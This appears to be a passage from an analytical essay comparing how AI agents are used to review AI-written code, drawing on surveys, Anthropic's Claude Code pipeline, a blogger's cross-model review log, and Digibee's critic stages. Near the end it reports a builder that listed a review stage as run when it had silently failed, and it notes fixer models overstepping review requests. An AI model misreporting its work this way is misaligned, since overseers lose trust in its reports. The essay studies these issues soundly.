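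*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 14% said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

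Teams seem to use AI reviewers mainly because of the volume of code to review. In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Osmani also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another company that sells to software teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and merges with no review rose by 31.3%. For a busy team, the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer may therefore be no review, and even a mediocre reviewer could look good by comparison.

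### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the checks that a typical change goes through:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a tool that flags suspicious code. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context.
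2. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the findings that survive by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always require a person.
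6. The tests run again on the latest version of the shared code with the change applied.
7. Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and the team then releases it gradually. If something breaks, the team can switch the feature off or revert the change, which means removing it from the code.

The third step separates finding faults from judging them, so the writer doesn't have to act every time a single reviewer objects.

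From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, reverting 5% of 1,000 changes means 50 reverts, while reverting 3% of 2,000 means 60.

These figures don't isolate the effect of AI review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that the company already ran its AI reviewer on nearly every pull request, so the improvement after June can't come from introducing it. A better reviewer could be part of the cause, but so could better tests or a better model writing the code. The share of reverts would also fall if the team split its work into smaller changes, or if it more often switched off a faulty feature or fixed it with another change instead of reverting. Incident rates, which the team also tracks, avoid some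 of these problems because they count a failure however the team fixes it.

The figures are more useful for judging the team's stated goal of merging most changes with at most one person involved, possibly the author, without more reverts or incidents. They suggest that a team can have models do most of the reading without reverting a larger share of its changes, at least when it has good tests and can undo mistakes quickly.

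### The objection that every reviewer is Claude

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) objects that the bug finders, the voters and the security reviewer are all the same model, so five Claude voters will share any blind spot Claude has. When paddo tried models on past changes to real software, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. These runs measured writing code, not reviewing it, but the repeated failures make the objection plausible.

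A shared blind spot probably matters more among the finders than among the voters. Voters can only remove findings, so they can't recover a bug that no finder reported. The process also has checks that don't depend on Claude noticing a fault, such as the automated tests, the gradual release and, for risky changes, human approval.

After Claude reviews a change, paddo has a model from another developer review it too, to get a different set of blind spots. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok independently found one of the serious bugs, which counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

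The 29 successful reviews reported 44 serious bugs in only about 10 changes, and 12 of those reviews were of a single large change. The log therefore doesn't show that Claude misses a serious bug in more than half of all changes.

The log also has no control in which Claude reviews the same change a second time. In Song's experiment, a second Claude review also found errors that the first had missed, so any second review might have found some of the bugs in this log. Claude's first reviews ran at medium effort, and more thorough ones might have caught more. In some cases, the programmer or agent added the code containing the bug between the two reviews, so Claude could not have seen it the first time.

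The grading was not independent either, because Claude decided which of the other models' findings were correct. It rejected about one in four, and this rejection rate is the log's only measure of false alarms. The rate could be too high, since a model may reject a real bug for the same reason that it missed it, or too low, since a model may accept a false claim that sounds convincing. A small model then extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo spot-checked them. Since 45 of the 51 reviews found a confirmed bug, the log also contains very few sound changes on which to measure false rejections.

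A better test would be fairly easy to run. After Claude's first review of a change, Claude and an outside model would each review the same version of it, and a person would grade the combined findings without knowing which model had made them. Until someone does this, the log gives a programmer in paddo's position, who often has no other person reviewing the code, a good reason to try a second model. But it is weak evidence about how much of the benefit comes from using a different model, which the controlled comparisons didn't settle either.

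### Accepted findings, delay and cost

Anthropic gives more figures for the commercial version of its reviewer. After the company began using it internally, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

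That last figure is far below paddo's one in four, partly because Anthropic's system filters out doubtful findings before anyone sees them. But the figure leaves out incorrect findings that engineers ignore without marking them, and a correct finding can be too trivial to act on. The share of findings that engineers fix would better measure the reviewer's value. Anthropic's dashboard shows each customer an acceptance rate, which is closer to this.

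In March, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. The total can be large for a company whose agents write most of its code. In September, more than 30,000 changes a day went into Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's. Reviewing 30,000 changes at those prices would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day, though small changes cost less than average to review. A company with that many changes has a strong reason to match the depth of each review to the risk of the change.

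Operators can also choose how certain a finding must be before they see it. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that the lowest effort setting shows only the most certain findings, while higher settings add less certain ones. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, states that findings don't block a merge, unlike in the Claude Code team's own process, so a false alarm takes the customer some time to read but doesn't delay the change.

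Hernandez (2026), in *Reviewer-gates*, describes a smaller system that comes closer to checking work against written values. Separate reviewer agents each enforce the rules for one area, such as the database. One rule requires any value with a fixed set of options, such as an order's status, to use a type that the software can check instead of free text. Each reviewer runs only when a change touches the relevant files, and the writer can't finish until all of them pass. Hernandez built the system because Claude kept breaking rules already in its standing instructions.

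Writing and reviewing a change this way takes 30 to 120 minutes, so Hernandez runs several at once and skips the reviewers for prototypes and small fixes. The report covers more than 50 changes, but its only evidence of quality is the programmer's satisfaction. It does not include counts of how many violations the reviewers caught or how often they rejected sound code.

The price of a review also does not include the work of building a good reviewer. In ZenBusiness' *Teaching Claude to Smell Code*, an engineer describes spending a month on prompts, rewriting the system's architecture three times and labelling its failures before colleagues found it useful.

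### What happens to the code after a finding

A valid review comment can still lead to a change that breaks correct code. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes replacing each role in a typical code review with an agent, which did not significantly change the average score. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but a weaker model assigned to fix them sometimes changed more than the review asked for. In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser read colours, and its patch passed every test until a change prompted by the review broke it. Softening the instructions to the fixing model reduced such damage.

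Deployed systems limit the problem by letting the writer reject findings. Claude Code's command for submitting a change first reviews the change, then fixes only the findings it judges valid. If the programmer lets it read comments from another company's review bot, it treats them as claims to check against the code. But the writer can also dismiss real faults this way, as often happened in the pipeline that Yang, Jiang and colleagues studied.

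Review loops can also fail to stop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's changes went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. It also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code rather than the change. The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. In paddo's system, which has no round limit, each round on the largest change found more refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

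### Critics outside code review

There are fewer field results for other kinds of work. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports an internal test at Anthropic in which Claude generated structured files and a separate grader checked them against a list of criteria. This setup raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Because 10 points was the maximum, the typical gain was probably smaller.

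The most informative report comes from Digibee, whose software connects business systems such as payment and customer databases. Models turn a customer's written specification into a pipeline, a series of automated steps that move and transform data. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) describes a pipeline builder with two critic stages, one of which can propose changes to the pipeline's outline before other model calls fill in the details. The researchers ran the builder with and without the critic stages on 14 specifications from customer projects.

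| Measure | Change when the critics were removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −34.4% | not given |
| Time | −27.5% | not given |
| Pipelines that were valid and ran | −2.4 points | −14.9 to 8.9 |
| Business rules implemented, 0 to 1 | −0.149 | −0.213 to −0.080 |
| Overall score from an LLM judge, 0 to 1 | −0.058 | −0.101 to −0.010 |

The critics made each pipeline about 52% more expensive and 38% slower to build, but they helped the builder follow the customer's business rules. A pipeline can break those rules and still run, which is the same kind of fault as in the Thursday reply. A company that measured only whether its pipelines ran would have seen no clear benefit from the critics and might have removed them.

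The evidence for that benefit depends on GPT-5.2, which judged the rules on a five-point scale. The difference is about 0.6 points. Chaves and colleagues describe the scores as noisy and did not check them against human ratings. Still, the interval for the difference is well away from zero, and the judge came from a different developer than the models that did most of the building. Digibee kept the version without critics as a cheaper option for drafts, which seems sensible.

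The researchers also found that an optional review stage had failed silently, though the builder's report listed it as having run. A company should therefore measure how often its reviewer returns a usable verdict, as well as how often those verdicts are right.

### Faults that leave no record

Recall is the hardest thing to measure in a deployed system, because nobody records a fault the reviewer misses unless someone notices it later. Anthropic turns each past incident into a test for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score rises. This measures recall on real failures rather than planted errors. A team using this method should also test the reviewer on correct changes, to count false rejections.

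A company could measure the effect of review directly by skipping it for a random sample of low-risk work and comparing what goes wrong with and without it. Software teams can do this more easily because they already record reverts and incidents. A support desk has no equivalent record. If the agent wrongly denies a refund, the company will find out only if the customer complains or somebody rereads the conversation, and a customer who finds bills confusing may accept the answer.
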